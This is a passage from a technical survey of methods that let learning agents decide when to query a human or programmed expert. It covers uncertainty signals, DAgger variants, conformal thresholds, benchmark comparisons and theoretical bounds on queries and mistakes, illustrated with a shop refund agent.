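If the shop also has a fraud specialist and a repair technician, the agent needs to learn which of them to ask. Training it the usual way requires every expert's answer on every past case, which takes much of the time the system is supposed to save. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) proposes an algorithm that queries at most one expert per case. It starts with a set of candidate rules for assigning cases to experts. For each past case, it picks an expert at random and is more likely to query them if the candidate rules disagree about that expert. It gives more weight to answers it was unlikely to request, which keeps the sample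 representative, and it discards rules that do clearly worse than the best one.

On ten standard datasets, the algorithm matched the accuracy of the usual method with less than 40% of the queries. Much of this reduction comes from the limit of one query per case. With two experts, that limit alone halves the number of queries, and with the 26 experts in one test, it cuts the number to under 4%. The experts were simulated, and each was always right about one class of cases and guessed about the others, so they were probably easier to tell apart than three colleagues in a shop. The query budget applies only to training, when the correct answers are already known, and not to queries the agent makes afterward.

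The cost of a query also depends on how busy the expert is. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) models this for online platforms, where posts that need human review wait in a queue and the system learns only from reviewed posts. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) derives the best threshold for a language model that sends its uncertain answers to such a queue. The threshold is 1 − M/w, where M replaces q and covers both the cost of the review and the delay that one more case adds. Suppose M is 1 when the refund manager's desk is clear and 3 when a dozen requests are waiting. The threshold then drops from 0.95 to 0.85 when she is busy, so the agent should settle some requests that it would take to her on a quiet day.

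Saketos and colleagues also deal with an agent that doesn't yet know how reliable its confidence is. If the first few answers reviewed at 90% confidence happen to be correct, the agent might conclude that such answers are safe, stop sending them for review, and never discover the mistake. Their algorithm, KL-PBD, guards against this by using a pessimistic estimate of the accuracy at each level of confidence. The estimate is very low when there are few reviews, so the agent asks more often. As reviews come in, the estimate rises towards the observed accuracy. The extra cost, compared with that of an agent that knew the true accuracies from the start, grows only with the logarithm of the number of cases if the true accuracies are clearly above or below the thresholds. In the worst case, it grows roughly with the square root of the number of cases.

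They tested this on mathematical and medical questions, measuring confidence by how many of 20 generated answers agreed. On the mathematical questions, an agent that took this measure at face value did about as well as KL-PBD. On the medical questions, the larger of two models was right only 79% of the time even when all 20 answers agreed. Taking the measure at face value there led to 20 to 65 times the extra cost of the best version of the algorithm. The analysis assumes that the experts are always right and that the accuracy at each level of confidence never changes. If accuracy fell at a level where the agent had stopped asking, the agent would not detect the drop because it would no longer receive expert reviews at that level.

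## How does an agent measure its uncertainty and set a threshold for querying?

An agent can't observe its own chance of being right, so it has to compute a stand-in, such as the agreement among generated answers that Saketos and colleagues used. Most stand-ins aren't probabilities, so the designer can't put them directly into the formula that sets the threshold by weighing the harm of a mistake against the burden of a query. The designer has to choose both a measure and the value at which it triggers a query.

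### Spread in the predictions

The uncertainty measure that takes the least computation is the entropy of the predicted action. This is −Σ p log p, summed over the possible actions, where p is the probability the agent gives each one. Entropy is zero when one action has all the probability and highest when all actions are equally likely. With logarithms to base 2, a prediction of 98% refund and 2% refusal has an entropy of 0.14 bits, and an even split between the two has 1 bit.

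Some designers use the highest probability instead of entropy, or the margin between the two highest probabilities. All three measures rank requests in the same order when there are two possible actions, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, an agent might give refund and refusal 50% each for a kettle and store credit 0%, while for a camera it gives refund 50% and the other two actions 25% each. The kettle is more uncertain by the margin because its top two probabilities are equal, but the camera has higher entropy, at 1.5 bits compared with 1.

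*Selective Agent Guidance via Entropy* (Bonetta, Merler and colleagues, 2026) trained small game-playing agents by trial and error. An agent could ask a vision-language model, which takes images as well as text, whenever its entropy exceeded a fixed share of the maximum. It then took the suggested action and trained to copy it. In six simple environments, the agents queried on 1.2% to 13.3% of training steps, and afterwards they played without help. In a card-matching game, the trained agent got the top score of 1.0, although the vision-language model scored 0 when it played alone. A DAgger-style learner that queried at every step reached 0.993 in that game but trained for only a quarter as many steps, so the selective agent made about half as many queries. In a maze with lava, asking for help lowered the agent's score from 0.945 to 0.688.

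Low entropy can also mean the agent has learned the wrong thing. Bonetta and colleagues warn that copying a mistaken suggestion concentrates probability on the mistake, which makes the agent less likely to ask in similar situations. If the refund manager accidentally clicks "refuse" on a rare kind of request, and the agent trains heavily on that one answer, it may not ask about such requests again.

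Another signal is disagreement in an ensemble, a set of models trained on the same task from different starting points or different samples of the data. If five models all predict a refund, the agent gives one, but if three predict a refund and two a refusal, it asks the expert. When actions are numbers, such as steering angles, the usual measure is the variance of the predictions. EnsembleDAgger, a variant of DAgger, hands control to the expert when this variance exceeds a threshold or when the average prediction is too far from the expert's action. The distance test needs the expert's action at every step, as Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024) point out in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*. A person teaching a car in a racing game would have to steer the whole time, even though the car would follow only some of that steering.

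All the models in an ensemble can also miss the same danger. Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*, describe a driving simulator run in which the car in front suddenly turned right. The human supervisor thought they needed to take over, but the ensemble's variance stayed below the threshold. In another run, the variance crossed the threshold on a curve that the agent was handling well. The researchers chose these moments to motivate a rival method, so they don't show how often such failures happen.

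An ensemble takes several times as much computation to train as one model. Dropout approximates an ensemble with less computation. The agent runs a single network many times on the same input, each time with a random part of the network switched off, and treats the results as predictions from many slightly different models. *When to ASK* (Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 runs with a dropout rate of 20% and divides the uncertainty into two parts. The first is the average entropy of the individual predictions, which measures the ambiguity that the runs share. The second, epistemic uncertainty, is the entropy of the averaged prediction minus that average entropy, and it measures how much the runs differ.

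Suppose half the runs give a 90% chance of a refund and half give 10%. The averaged prediction is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Each run's prediction has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, so the other 0.53 bits are epistemic uncertainty. If every run gave 50%, the total would still be 1 bit, but none of it would be epistemic.

Monteiro and colleagues then add the two parts together and compare the sum with a single threshold. The sum is the entropy of the averaged prediction, so separating the parts doesn't affect when the agent asks. They argue that the agent should seek outside advice in ambiguous situations too.

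In one experiment, an agent had to cross a grid with holes in it and could ask a language model for the next move. On 6×6 grids, it reached the goal 93% of the time, both alone and with the largest language model. It asked that model on 24% of steps, but the answers rarely changed its move. An agent trained on 8×8 grids never reached the goal on 4×4 grids alone, but did so 95% of the time with either of the two largest language models. It asked at every step on the 4×4 grids. The uncertainty signal had evidently detected that the small grids were unfamiliar, but always asking would have worked just as well.

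### The two teachers

An agent that measures its uncertainty by the entropy of its predictions can't distinguish its own ignorance from variation in the expert's answers, so it may never stop querying. Suppose two managers take turns at the refund desk. When a purchase is one day over the limit, one always refunds and the other always refuses, and the agent can't see who is on duty. After a thousand answers, it predicts a 50% chance of a refund, which is accurate but has the highest possible entropy, 1 bit. If the agent queries whenever entropy exceeds 0.5 bits, it will ask about one-day-late purchases for as long as it runs.

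Disagreement between models can be a better signal, because it may shrink as data come in. If the expert's record is evenly split between refunds and refusals, the estimated share of refunds has a standard error of 5 percentage points after 100 answers and about 1.6 after 1,000, so models that predict the share come to agree. But if the models predict only the more likely decision and each trains on its own random sample of the record, they can keep disagreeing however long the record gets, because some samples contain slightly more refunds and others slightly more refusals. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* raises a similar objection to action-based signals, because having several valid actions can keep disagreement high even where the agent has plenty of data.

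Comparing the agent's action with the expert's doesn't help either, because human experts often choose different actions in the same situation. Suppose one driving teacher passes an obstacle by steering one unit to the left and another by steering one unit to the right. An agent that has learned the average steers straight at the obstacle. Its action is always one unit away from that of whichever teacher is present, so if it queries whenever the difference exceeds a threshold below one unit, it never stops querying. Biré and colleagues raise this objection to EnsembleDAgger and a related method, LazyDAgger.

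Asking every time is sometimes right. If the refund agent must decide as the manager on duty would, it is right only half the time by itself, and each query ensures one correct decision. If either decision is acceptable, it has no reason to ask. The agent's mistake is to expect each answer to make the next query unnecessary. Seeing the rota might do that, because the agent would then need only a few answers from each manager.

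### Uncertainty about the expert or about oneself

In DAgger and its variants, the agent's policy is also its model of the expert, so uncertainty about its own action is uncertainty about the expert's. Monteiro and colleagues' agent learned only from rewards, so its entropy reflects uncertainty about which move is best and doesn't depend on which language model gives the advice. Bonetta and colleagues' agents learned partly from rewards and partly by copying the teacher, so their entropy mixes uncertainty about the best move with uncertainty about what the teacher would do.

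An agent's confidence in its own choice can be misleading if its job is to decide as the expert would. A refund agent that had learned from customer ratings might be 99% sure that the owner of the scratched lamp would like a voucher but have no idea what the manager would do. It might also be undecided between a voucher and a refund even though the manager's past decisions make it obvious that she would refund. The agent's own doubt is relevant if its job is to get good results, but Bonetta and colleagues concede that entropy doesn't estimate whether the teacher will help in a given situation.

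Ilhan, Gow and Perez-Liebana (2021) proposed advice imitation, in which the agent trains a model of the teacher on the advice it has already received and keeps that model separate from its own policy. When its uncertainty is low, the agent follows the model's advice instead of querying the teacher again. The refund agent, for example, could use three answers about customers who were in hospital to decide a fourth such request, regardless of its own policy. The number of queries saved depends on the uncertainty estimate, and if that estimate is too low, the agent follows advice the teacher wouldn't have given.

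### Predicting errors, novelty and risk

A designer can also train a separate model to predict when the agent will go wrong. SafeDAgger uses a classifier to predict whether a situation is safe enough for the agent to act. If it isn't, the expert takes over until the classifier predicts that it's safe again. LazyDAgger trains its classifier to predict whether the agent's action would differ from the expert's by more than a set amount, so the expert doesn't have to act at every step just to compare the two.

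A refund agent could train a similar model on requests where it recorded both its own prediction and the manager's decision. Such a model might reveal that the agent is often wrong about photographs even when its entropy is low. But the model needs examples of the agent's mistakes, can't learn from mistakes nobody has noticed, and becomes outdated as the agent improves. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control* notes that a cautious safety classifier can still query the expert very often.

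AIM, a method from Cai and colleagues, learns a score for how likely the expert is to intervene. It trains the score towards −1 for the expert's actions, and towards +1 for the agent's action in the same situation if the two actions are too far apart. It then passes these values back along recorded runs, so the score can rise some steps before a mistake. As the agent comes to act like the expert, fewer situations raise the score and the agent queries less often. Cai and colleagues report a 40% improvement over a rival method, ThriftyDAgger, in the human effort spent on takeovers and in learning efficiency. The expert has to watch and correct several runs before the agent can start deciding when to ask.

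An agent can use state novelty to decide when to query the expert, asking when a situation is unlike those in its training data. This doesn't require predicting actions. In RND-DAgger, the method of Biré and colleagues, a network with random, fixed settings turns each situation into a list of arbitrary numbers. A second network trains to reproduce those numbers for the situations in the expert's data. Its error becomes low for familiar situations but stays high for new ones, so the error serves as a measure of novelty. CRSAIL, the method proposed in *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control*, uses a simpler measure, the distance to the fifth-nearest situation in the expert's data.

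The two teachers don't cause trouble for a novelty signal, because one-day-late purchases become familiar once the agent has seen plenty of them, whichever manager decided them. But some novelty is irrelevant to the decision. A cracked samovar may be far from every item in the shop's records, though anyone could guess that the manager would treat it like a kettle. The signal also stays low in familiar situations that the agent handles badly. Distances are hard to use when a situation is a whole camera image, as Cai and colleagues note, because many differences between two images don't affect the decision.

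None of these signals measures how bad a mistake would be, so ThriftyDAgger supplements its ensemble's disagreement with a network that assesses safety. *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Abouelazm, Klingebiel and colleagues, 2026) makes risk part of the signal. Its agent predicts a range of possible total rewards for each action instead of just the average. A wide spread at the bad end means the action could turn out very badly. The agent measures epistemic uncertainty by comparing several such predictions from separate output layers trained on different parts of its experience. It asks for advice if either measure is too high.

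Querying the expert can help even when more experience wouldn't reduce the agent's uncertainty. At a junction where a building blocks the view, the spread of outcomes stays wide however often the agent has driven there. The expert in this study could still help because it was a program that knew the positions of all the vehicles, including those the agent couldn't see. A refund agent is in the same position if its manager can ring the hospital and the agent can't.

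### From a signal to a threshold

The simplest threshold is a number the designer picks by hand or by trial and error, but it rarely carries over from one task to another. In CRSAIL's comparison on three simulated robot tasks, EnsembleDAgger needed a different variance threshold for each task (0.01, 0.03 and 0.1). Monteiro and colleagues searched for thresholds automatically and got values above 0.9 when the advice came from several mid-sized language models, but below 0.55 for one of the smallest models and for the largest. They think the higher thresholds were needed to keep out unreliable advice, which would mean the threshold depended on the quality of the adviser as well as the agent's uncertainty.

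A fixed threshold also becomes outdated as the agent learns. Abouelazm and colleagues instead check whether each measurement exceeds a chosen percentile of recent ones. With a single signal and the 90th percentile, the refund agent would ask about roughly the most doubtful tenth of its requests, whatever the signal's units. This makes the manager's workload predictable, but the agent would still ask about a tenth of its requests after it had learned everything it could. If the shop switched to selling concert tickets and most requests became doubtful, the agent would soon return to asking about only a tenth of them. ThriftyDAgger also uses percentile-based thresholds to target a query rate that the designer sets in advance.

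In a task with many steps, a single threshold can also make control switch back and forth between the agent and the expert. If the signal wavers around 0.5 during the refund agent's dispute with the supplier, the manager and the agent would take turns writing messages. LazyDAgger returns control to the agent only at a second threshold, well below the one that triggers a handover. AIM starts a query when its learned score is high and ends it when the agent's action is close enough to the expert's, which the agent can observe while the expert is in control. RND-DAgger returns control once the situation has been familiar for a minimum number of steps in a row.

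Abouelazm and colleagues tested whether such a pause matters. In their main version, the agent followed the expert for five steps after each request and couldn't ask again for the next five. After training, the agent drove without the expert through simulated junctions it hadn't met before. With advice allowed for up to 50% of training, it succeeded in 74% of runs in moderately dense traffic and 61% in the densest, compared with 67% and 55% for an agent trained without advice. When each request brought only one step of advice, the results were no better than without advice, at 67% and 53%. Raising the limit to 75% of training reduced success to 64% and 47%. The gains are about as large as the variation between training runs, and each version had only three, so the ranking of the best settings could easily change.

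Reinforcement learning can replace the threshold. The agent learns a rule for when to ask by trial and error, with a reward for good results and a deduction for every query. The rule can use anything about the situation, so the agent might learn to ask about cameras on Mondays and never about kettles. However, the expert must be available throughout training, which may take so many decisions that a manager with time to answer the queries would hardly need an agent.

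### What conformal prediction guarantees

CRSAIL sets its novelty threshold using conformal prediction, a method with a mathematical guarantee for choosing a threshold from past scores. Before the main training, the agent does the task by itself and records a novelty score for each of the N situations it meets. The designer picks α between 0 and 1. The method sorts the scores from lowest to highest and takes the mth score as the threshold R, where m is (N + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up. With N = 99 and α = 0.1, m is 90, so R is the 90th-lowest score.

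A new score will be at most R with probability at least 1 − α if the old scores and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that every order in which they could have arrived is equally likely. The new score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and in 90 of them it is no higher than R. This guarantee holds for any distribution of scores, even if the scores are a poor measure of novelty.

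CRSAIL guarantees a limit on how often the agent queries the expert, but not that the agent is right when it doesn't query. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control* acknowledges that the assumption behind this guarantee fails in practice. Neighbouring situations in a run resemble each other, and the agent's policy changes as it trains, so later scores come from a different distribution than the scores that set the threshold.

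The guarantee is very weak at the settings that worked best. The researchers used α = 0.93 for two tasks and 0.95 for the third, so even under ideal conditions the theorem guarantees only that at least 5 to 7% of situations will not trigger a query. The actual query rates were far lower than 93%, because each answer joins the expert's data and makes the situations around it familiar. The researchers kept R fixed to preserve this effect. When they recalibrated it during training, the query rate stopped falling. α was still convenient to set because it hardly had to change between tasks, whereas EnsembleDAgger's threshold had to change tenfold.

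The table compares CRSAIL with competing methods on three simulated tasks: balancing a double pendulum, pushing an object with a robot arm, and making a one-legged robot hop. Each cell gives the total number of queries as a share of DAgger's and, in brackets, how many of 25 runs reached at least 95% of the expert's reward. DAgger made about 15,500, 2,000 and 10,200 queries per run on the three tasks, in that order.

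| Method | Double pendulum | Pusher | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAgger | 100% (25) | 100% (25) | 100% (25) |
| EnsembleDAgger | 10.0% (22) | 54.2% (25) | 86.2% (25) |
| ThriftyDAgger | 9.8% (22) | 64.5% (17) | 27.6% (22) |
| CRSAIL | 3.4% (25) | 28.3% (25) | 36.7% (24) |

CRSAIL needed the fewest queries on the first two tasks but did worse than ThriftyDAgger on the third. The expert in the hopping task usually fell after a few hops, so its data included situations that led to a fall, and being close to that data did not indicate safety. The researchers tuned the other methods to query as little as possible while still succeeding in most runs, which may explain some of the failures in brackets. All the experts were trained neural networks, and a person would probably have given less consistent answers.

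Conformal prediction can also give the agent a list of decisions that includes the expert's with a chosen probability, if the score measures how badly the agent predicted the expert's past decisions. Suppose the refund agent takes 99 past requests that it didn't train on and scores each as 1 minus the probability it had given to what the manager actually did. With α = 0.1, say the 90th-lowest score is 0.7. For a new request, the agent lists every decision to which it gives a probability of at least 0.3. If the requests are exchangeable, this list includes the manager's decision at least 90% of the time. If the agent gives an 80% probability to a refund for a kettle, only the refund is on the list, so the agent acts. If it gives 45% to a refund for a camera, 40% to refusal and 15% to store credit, it asks the manager, because both refund and refusal are on the list.

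The agent acts without asking only when the list has one entry, so it acts wrongly without asking on at most 10% of all requests. But if it acts without asking on only half of the requests, up to 20% of those actions could be wrong. Like any limit on the error rate, the guarantee holds only on average, here over all kinds of requests and over the choice of past cases. If one request in fifty involves a hospital, the agent could get every one of them wrong without exceeding the limit. The guarantee no longer holds when the mix of requests changes or the manager changes her mind. One variant, ConformalDAgger, uses uncertainty about the expert's actions to detect such changes in the expert's policy.

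### A test of many methods at once

Danesh and colleagues built YRC-Bench to compare rules for when to query an expert on the same set of tasks. The agent has mastered an easier version of each task and then faces a harder or unfamiliar one, with help available from an expert it has never worked with. The 19 environments are three small grid puzzles, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. They trained and evaluated more than 2,600 rules from 23 methods.

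The simplest methods are always asking, never asking and tossing a coin at every step to decide whether to ask. A slightly better random method asks with a fixed probability that the designer tunes. Five methods use scores based on the agent's predicted actions, such as entropy, the highest probability or the margin. Others use Deep SVDD, a novelty detector that learns a boundary around familiar situations, and the agent asks when a situation falls outside it. The researchers also used reinforcement learning to train rules for when to ask, on the test tasks and with the expert present. A real agent couldn't be trained this way, but the researchers use these rules to estimate what is achievable.

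The expert isn't available before the test, so a designer has to choose the threshold without it. Danesh and colleagues do this by simulating the situation on the easier tasks, where the trained agent acts as the expert and a deliberately undertrained copy acts as the agent. They try thresholds at every tenth percentile of the copy's confidence scores and keep the one that does best. This worked well, since choosing the threshold under the real test conditions instead barely improved most results.

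The most successful methods each came first in only three of the 19 environments. Such low counts are partly to be expected, because 16 methods shared the 19 first places, leaving out the rules that trained on the test tasks, and several were similar enough to split the wins. Stronger evidence against the methods is that asking at random, with a tuned probability, beat the more elaborate ones in several environments. This suggests that the signals carried little information there about when the agent needed help. Scores based on predicted actions did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19 environments.

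Practical methods fell far short of the best achievable rule in many environments. Replacing a method's rule with one trained on the test tasks improved results substantially in 10 of the 19. The gap was clearest in the five robot-arm tasks, where even the weakest rule trained on the test tasks beat the best practical method. In a task of packing pairs of objects into boxes, it scored 0.83 against 0.73, about 14% higher. In the other four, the trained rules scored at least 21%, 31%, 35% and 40% higher. Some practical methods nearly matched the trained rules in three environments, including a grid with lava, where the dangerous steps are easy to distinguish from the safe ones.

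Danesh and colleagues conclude that a single threshold on a single signal is too simple a rule. That is plausible, but their comparison can't establish it, because the trained rules were more flexible and had also been trained on the test tasks with the real expert. Some of their advantage must come from this exposure to the agent's failures. In 15 of the 19 environments, the trained rules also did better when they were given the situation directly than when they were given only the agent's internal features or predicted probabilities. This suggests that an agent trained only to do a task may not represent its own weaknesses in a form that a simple rule can use.

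The benchmark tests the agent's uncertainty about its own policy, since no method in it learns a model of the expert before the test. It applies the same penalty to every query within a run, and all its experts are programs. A refund agent that had records of two hundred of the manager's past decisions would have information that none of these 23 methods could use.

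## What can be proved about making few queries and few mistakes?

Suppose the shop sells 1,024 products, and the manager gives refunds on all but one, whose maker won't take returns. The agent knows this but not which product is the exception, so it has 1,024 candidate policies, one of which describes her exactly. She is also deterministic, meaning she always decides the same request the same way.

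A cautious agent queries her whenever the remaining candidates disagree about a request, then crosses off every candidate that her answer contradicts. It never makes a mistake, because it acts alone only when all the remaining candidates agree, and the true one is among them. Each query eliminates at least one candidate, so the agent needs at most 1,023 queries. In this shop it may need all 1,023, because each time she approves a refund on a new product, the agent can cross off only one candidate.

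A bolder agent never queries and follows the majority of the remaining candidates. Whenever it is wrong, at least half of those candidates were wrong too and can be eliminated, so after ten mistakes at most one is left. In this shop it would make only one mistake, on the excluded product. But this holds only if the agent finds out when it is wrong. If it refunds the excluded product and nobody objects, it will keep doing so.

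### Answering "I don't know"

Li, Littman and Walsh (2008), in *Knows What It Knows*, formalised the cautious approach as KWIK learning, named after the initials of the title. For each case, the learner either makes a prediction or answers "I don't know", and it sees the correct answer only if it says "I don't know". A run fails if any prediction is inaccurate, and the probability of failure must stay below a chosen limit. The number of "I don't know" answers must also have a fixed bound, even if an adversary picks the cases. The accuracy guarantee assumes realizability. In alignment research, jessicat (2016) makes a similar case in *Reliable prediction*, arguing that if one wrong prediction can cause a catastrophe, a predictor of human behaviour should either be reliable or indicate when it might not be.

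The number of queries a KWIK learner needs depends on more than the number of candidates. If the manager's policy consisted of ten separate yes-or-no rules, such as whether she waives the deadline for illness, and each request depended on only one rule, there would again be 1,024 candidates, but ten answers would be enough to identify the policy. Some ordinary policies take many more queries. Suppose she gives a refund only if every condition she cares about is met, and there are 20 conditions she might care about. An agent that refuses the refund whenever it is unsure, and is told about its mistakes, makes at most 21 of them, while a KWIK learner may need on the order of a thousand queries.

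Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, studied agents that may make a few mistakes. Suppose the refund agent may make one. For each request, it counts the candidates that give the less popular answer. If there are at least 32, it queries the expert, whose reply eliminates at least 32 candidates, so it makes at most 32 such queries. Otherwise, it follows the majority. If the majority is wrong, fewer than 32 candidates survive, and the agent switches to cautious querying, which takes at most 30 more queries.

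Permitting one mistake therefore reduces the worst case from 1,023 queries to about 60, and adjusting the cutoff as candidates disappear reduces it further, to about 45. In general, with N candidates and k permitted mistakes, (k + 1) × N^(1/(k + 1)) queries are enough. For 1,024 candidates, that is about 30 queries with two mistakes and 20 with four. With ten mistakes, the agent can follow the majority and needs no queries.

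In this model the agent learns the correct answer to every case, including those it decided by itself. Hearing about its mistakes would be enough, but the refund agent often doesn't hear about them. However, some algorithms make only the kind of mistake that people report. Suppose the manager refuses any request that shows at least one of her warning signs. With 20 possible signs, there are over a million candidate rules. Sayedi and colleagues give an algorithm for rules of this form. The agent refuses if the request shows a sign that it knows she minds, and pays if it knows she minds none of the signs shown. Otherwise, it queries if it is unsure about exactly one sign and refuses if it is unsure about two or more.

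Each query settles one sign, and each mistake settles at least two, because the manager would have paid and so can't mind any of the signs involved. The agent therefore makes at most ten mistakes, and each one reduces the maximum number of queries, which starts at 20, by two. All the mistakes are wrongful refusals, which customers do complain about.

These bounds assume a deterministic expert, but people aren't deterministic. If the manager approves a refund on the excluded product by mistake, the cautious agent eliminates the true candidate. Every remaining candidate then predicts a refund for that product, so the agent never asks about it again.

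KWIK learners can handle random answers, but they need many more of them. The bound from Li and colleagues is about 740 queries to estimate how often the manager approves just one kind of request, such as those that are one day late, to within 5 percentage points with 95% reliability.

### Choosing which situations to ask about

Refund requests arrive by themselves, so the agent only has to decide whether to query each one. Before a task with many steps, such as the dispute with the supplier, an agent could also ask the expert about situations that haven't come up yet, but it would have to choose which ones. In *Active Imitation Learning*, Judah, Fern and colleagues (2014) give the agent a simulator of the task and let it ask the expert what she would do in any single situation. The aim is to match her with fewer answers than a set of full demonstrations would contain.

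They turn the problem into ordinary active learning, in which a learner can draw as many unlabelled cases as it likes and only the labels it requests are counted. One classic algorithm asks for a label only when two candidates that fit all the earlier labels disagree, which is the cautious agent's rule again. It works better here because the cases arrive at random instead of in the worst possible order, and because a small error rate is acceptable. Suppose the manager accepts late returns up to some number of days, and the agent wants to be wrong about at most one return in a thousand. It needs roughly a thousand labels if it asks about every case it draws, but roughly ten if it asks only about cases between the latest return it knows she accepts and the earliest it knows she refuses.

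To use this in a task with many steps, the agent needs a sample of the situations the expert would get into, which it can't generate without asking her to act. Asking about arbitrary situations wastes her time. Judah and colleagues give the example of learning to balance a bicycle, where it is pointless to ask what to do once a fall is unavoidable.

In active forward training, the agent first learns what the expert does in the opening situation. It then simulates that step to see which situations follow, learns what the expert does in those, and continues until it has a separate policy for each step. A second algorithm, RAIL, learns one policy for all steps. It trains as many times as the task has steps, each time on situations that its previous version reached. After the first round, the policy gets the opening step mostly right, so the next round includes realistic situations for the second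 step, and so on.

If the error rate in each round is at most e and the task has T steps, the total loss compared with the expert is at most e × T² for forward training and e × T³ for RAIL. Errors can therefore compound at least as badly as in behaviour cloning, but the savings in queries can outweigh this. To keep the total loss below r in favourable cases, RAIL needs on the order of T × log(T³/r) answers, while learning from demonstrations needs T³/r. For a task of 100 steps and r = 1, that is about 1,400 answers compared with a million, ignoring constant factors. In unfavourable cases, RAIL could need 100 times as many answers as learning from demonstrations. Judah and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can save as many queries without this risk.

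These results assume a deterministic expert whose policy is among the candidates, and a simulator that the agent can restart at will. The refund manager could answer hypothetical questions about a dispute, but nobody has a good simulator of the supplier's lawyer. With a bad one, the agent would ask the manager about letters the lawyer would never send.

### When the expert's answers vary

*Selective Sampling and Imitation Learning via Online Regression* (Sekhari, Sridharan and colleagues, 2023) allows for an expert whose answers are partly random. Its algorithm, SAGE, uses her answers to fit a model that estimates the probability of each action. If the model gives a refund a probability of 80% and a refusal 20%, the margin between them is 0.6. SAGE also considers every other model in its class that stays close to its past predictions on the requests it has queried, and finds the largest distance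 between any of these models' predictions for the new request and the current model's. In the simplest version, SAGE queries the expert if the margin is at most twice that distance.

Suppose both the kettle and the camera have a margin of 0.6. For the kettle, the agent has enough data that no plausible model differs from the current one by more than 0.1, so it acts. For the camera, some plausible model differs by 0.4. Twice that is 0.8, which exceeds the margin, so the agent asks.

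The agent therefore asks when a plausible model might reverse its choice, even if the manager is unpredictable. If she approves 70% of requests that are one day late, the margin is about 0.4, and the agent stops asking once the distance falls below 0.2. SAGE largely avoids the problem of the two managers who take turns at the desk, but if their decisions split almost exactly evenly, the margin stays close to zero and the agent keeps asking.

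The bounds count such requests separately. For any ε between 0 and 1, let T_ε be the number of requests on which the expert's own margin is at most ε. Let R measure how much worse the fitted models predict than the best model in the class, which for N candidate models is at most about log N. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bounds are:

- extra mistakes: ε × T_ε + R/ε
- queries: T_ε + R × E/ε²

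Here E is the eluder dimension, the length of the longest series of requests that can each still surprise the agent. A request can surprise the agent if some candidate agrees closely with the truth on all the earlier requests but disagrees on this one. If one product among 1,024 is excluded, E is 1,023, because even a thousand approvals don't show whether the next product is excluded. With ten separate rules E is 10, and for a model that adds up d weighted features it is about d.

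With 1,024 candidates and an expert whose margin is always above 0.4, the bounds are about 17 extra mistakes and 43 × E queries, or about 430 queries for the ten rules and 44,000 for the excluded product. Apart from the logarithmic factors, neither bound grows with the number of requests, so the agent queries the expert on a shrinking share of them.

Sekhari and colleagues also prove that the query bound must depend on something like the eluder dimension. For 10,000 requests, they construct a class of 100 candidates on which any algorithm that makes fewer than 100 queries must make at least 100 extra mistakes for some expert. If the requests come independently from a fixed mix, a modified algorithm replaces the eluder dimension with a quantity that is never larger.

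The extra mistakes are counted relative to an agent that always takes the expert's most likely action. By this standard, the agent should refund every request that is one day late, although the manager refuses 30% of them. This makes sense if her refusals are slips, but not if she has reasons that the agent can't see. The proof also assumes that the same request always has the same probability of approval. This assumption fails if the manager approves more readily after her fiftieth query of the day, or if she changes her mind about late returns.

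For tasks with several steps, Sekhari and colleagues propose RAVIOLI, which applies the same query rule throughout, with a separate model for each step. Its bounds depend on low margins only in situations that the expert's best policy would reach. They therefore don't get worse if the manager is unsure how to answer a lawyer's letter that only the agent's threats could have provoked.

They also prove that demonstrations from a noisy expert can be nearly useless. In one constructed task, any method that learns only from demonstrations needs twice as many for each added step, or about a million for 20 steps. This may be because an expert who takes the best action 75% of the time at each step completes 20 steps without a mistake in only about one of 315 demonstrations. Demonstrations may be enough for the easier goal of copying the expert, mistakes included.

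### Tasks that can't restart

RAVIOLI learns over many episodes of fixed length and needs a task that restarts after each one, so a disastrous step spoils at most one episode. KWIK learning and SAGE need no restarts, but only because they compare the agent's decisions with the expert's on the same series of cases. If the agent's threat leads to a lawsuit, they compare its next decisions with what the manager would do during the lawsuit, and the threat counts as a single mistake. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* objects that an agent can ruin everything and still count as successful by this measure, because no later action makes any difference.

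In other methods, the agent learns partly by failing. In *Blending Autonomous Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning*, by Walsh, Hewlett and Morrison (2011), the agent reports the total reward it expects from each episode, and the teacher gives a demonstration only if she would do clearly better. If the agent underestimates the reward it could get, the demonstration saves it a long search. For example, a combination lock with 20 switches has about a million settings, but one demonstration shows the agent which one opens it. If the agent overestimates the reward, it gets no help and discovers its mistake by failing. This is efficient if a failure wastes only one episode, but the manager can't let the agent learn by signing a bad settlement.

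If some mistakes are permanent and the agent knows nothing about its options, it can't reliably avoid those mistakes by trial and error. Suppose one of two buttons leads to good results forever and the other to bad results forever. Pressing one to find out which it is could make the bad results permanent, so the agent needs prior knowledge or someone to ask.

### Multiplying the chances of survival

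In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) define the payoff at each step as the chance of avoiding catastrophe at that step, given that none has happened so far. The chance of getting through the whole task without catastrophe is the product of these payoffs. An agent with a payoff of 0.999 at every step gets through 1,000 steps only 37% of the time. Regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries to approach zero as the task gets longer.

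The agent never observes the payoffs, because one can see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was, so it learns only from the mentor's answers. It applies those answers to new situations by assuming local generalization, which means that an action the mentor took in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar situation as the action she would take there. The difference in safety is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

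Even so, Plaut and colleagues prove that the problem is impossible in general. For any algorithm whose share of queries goes to zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning the agent almost certainly causes a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly avoid. In their proof, situations lie along a line divided into sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is safe in one section gives no information about the others.

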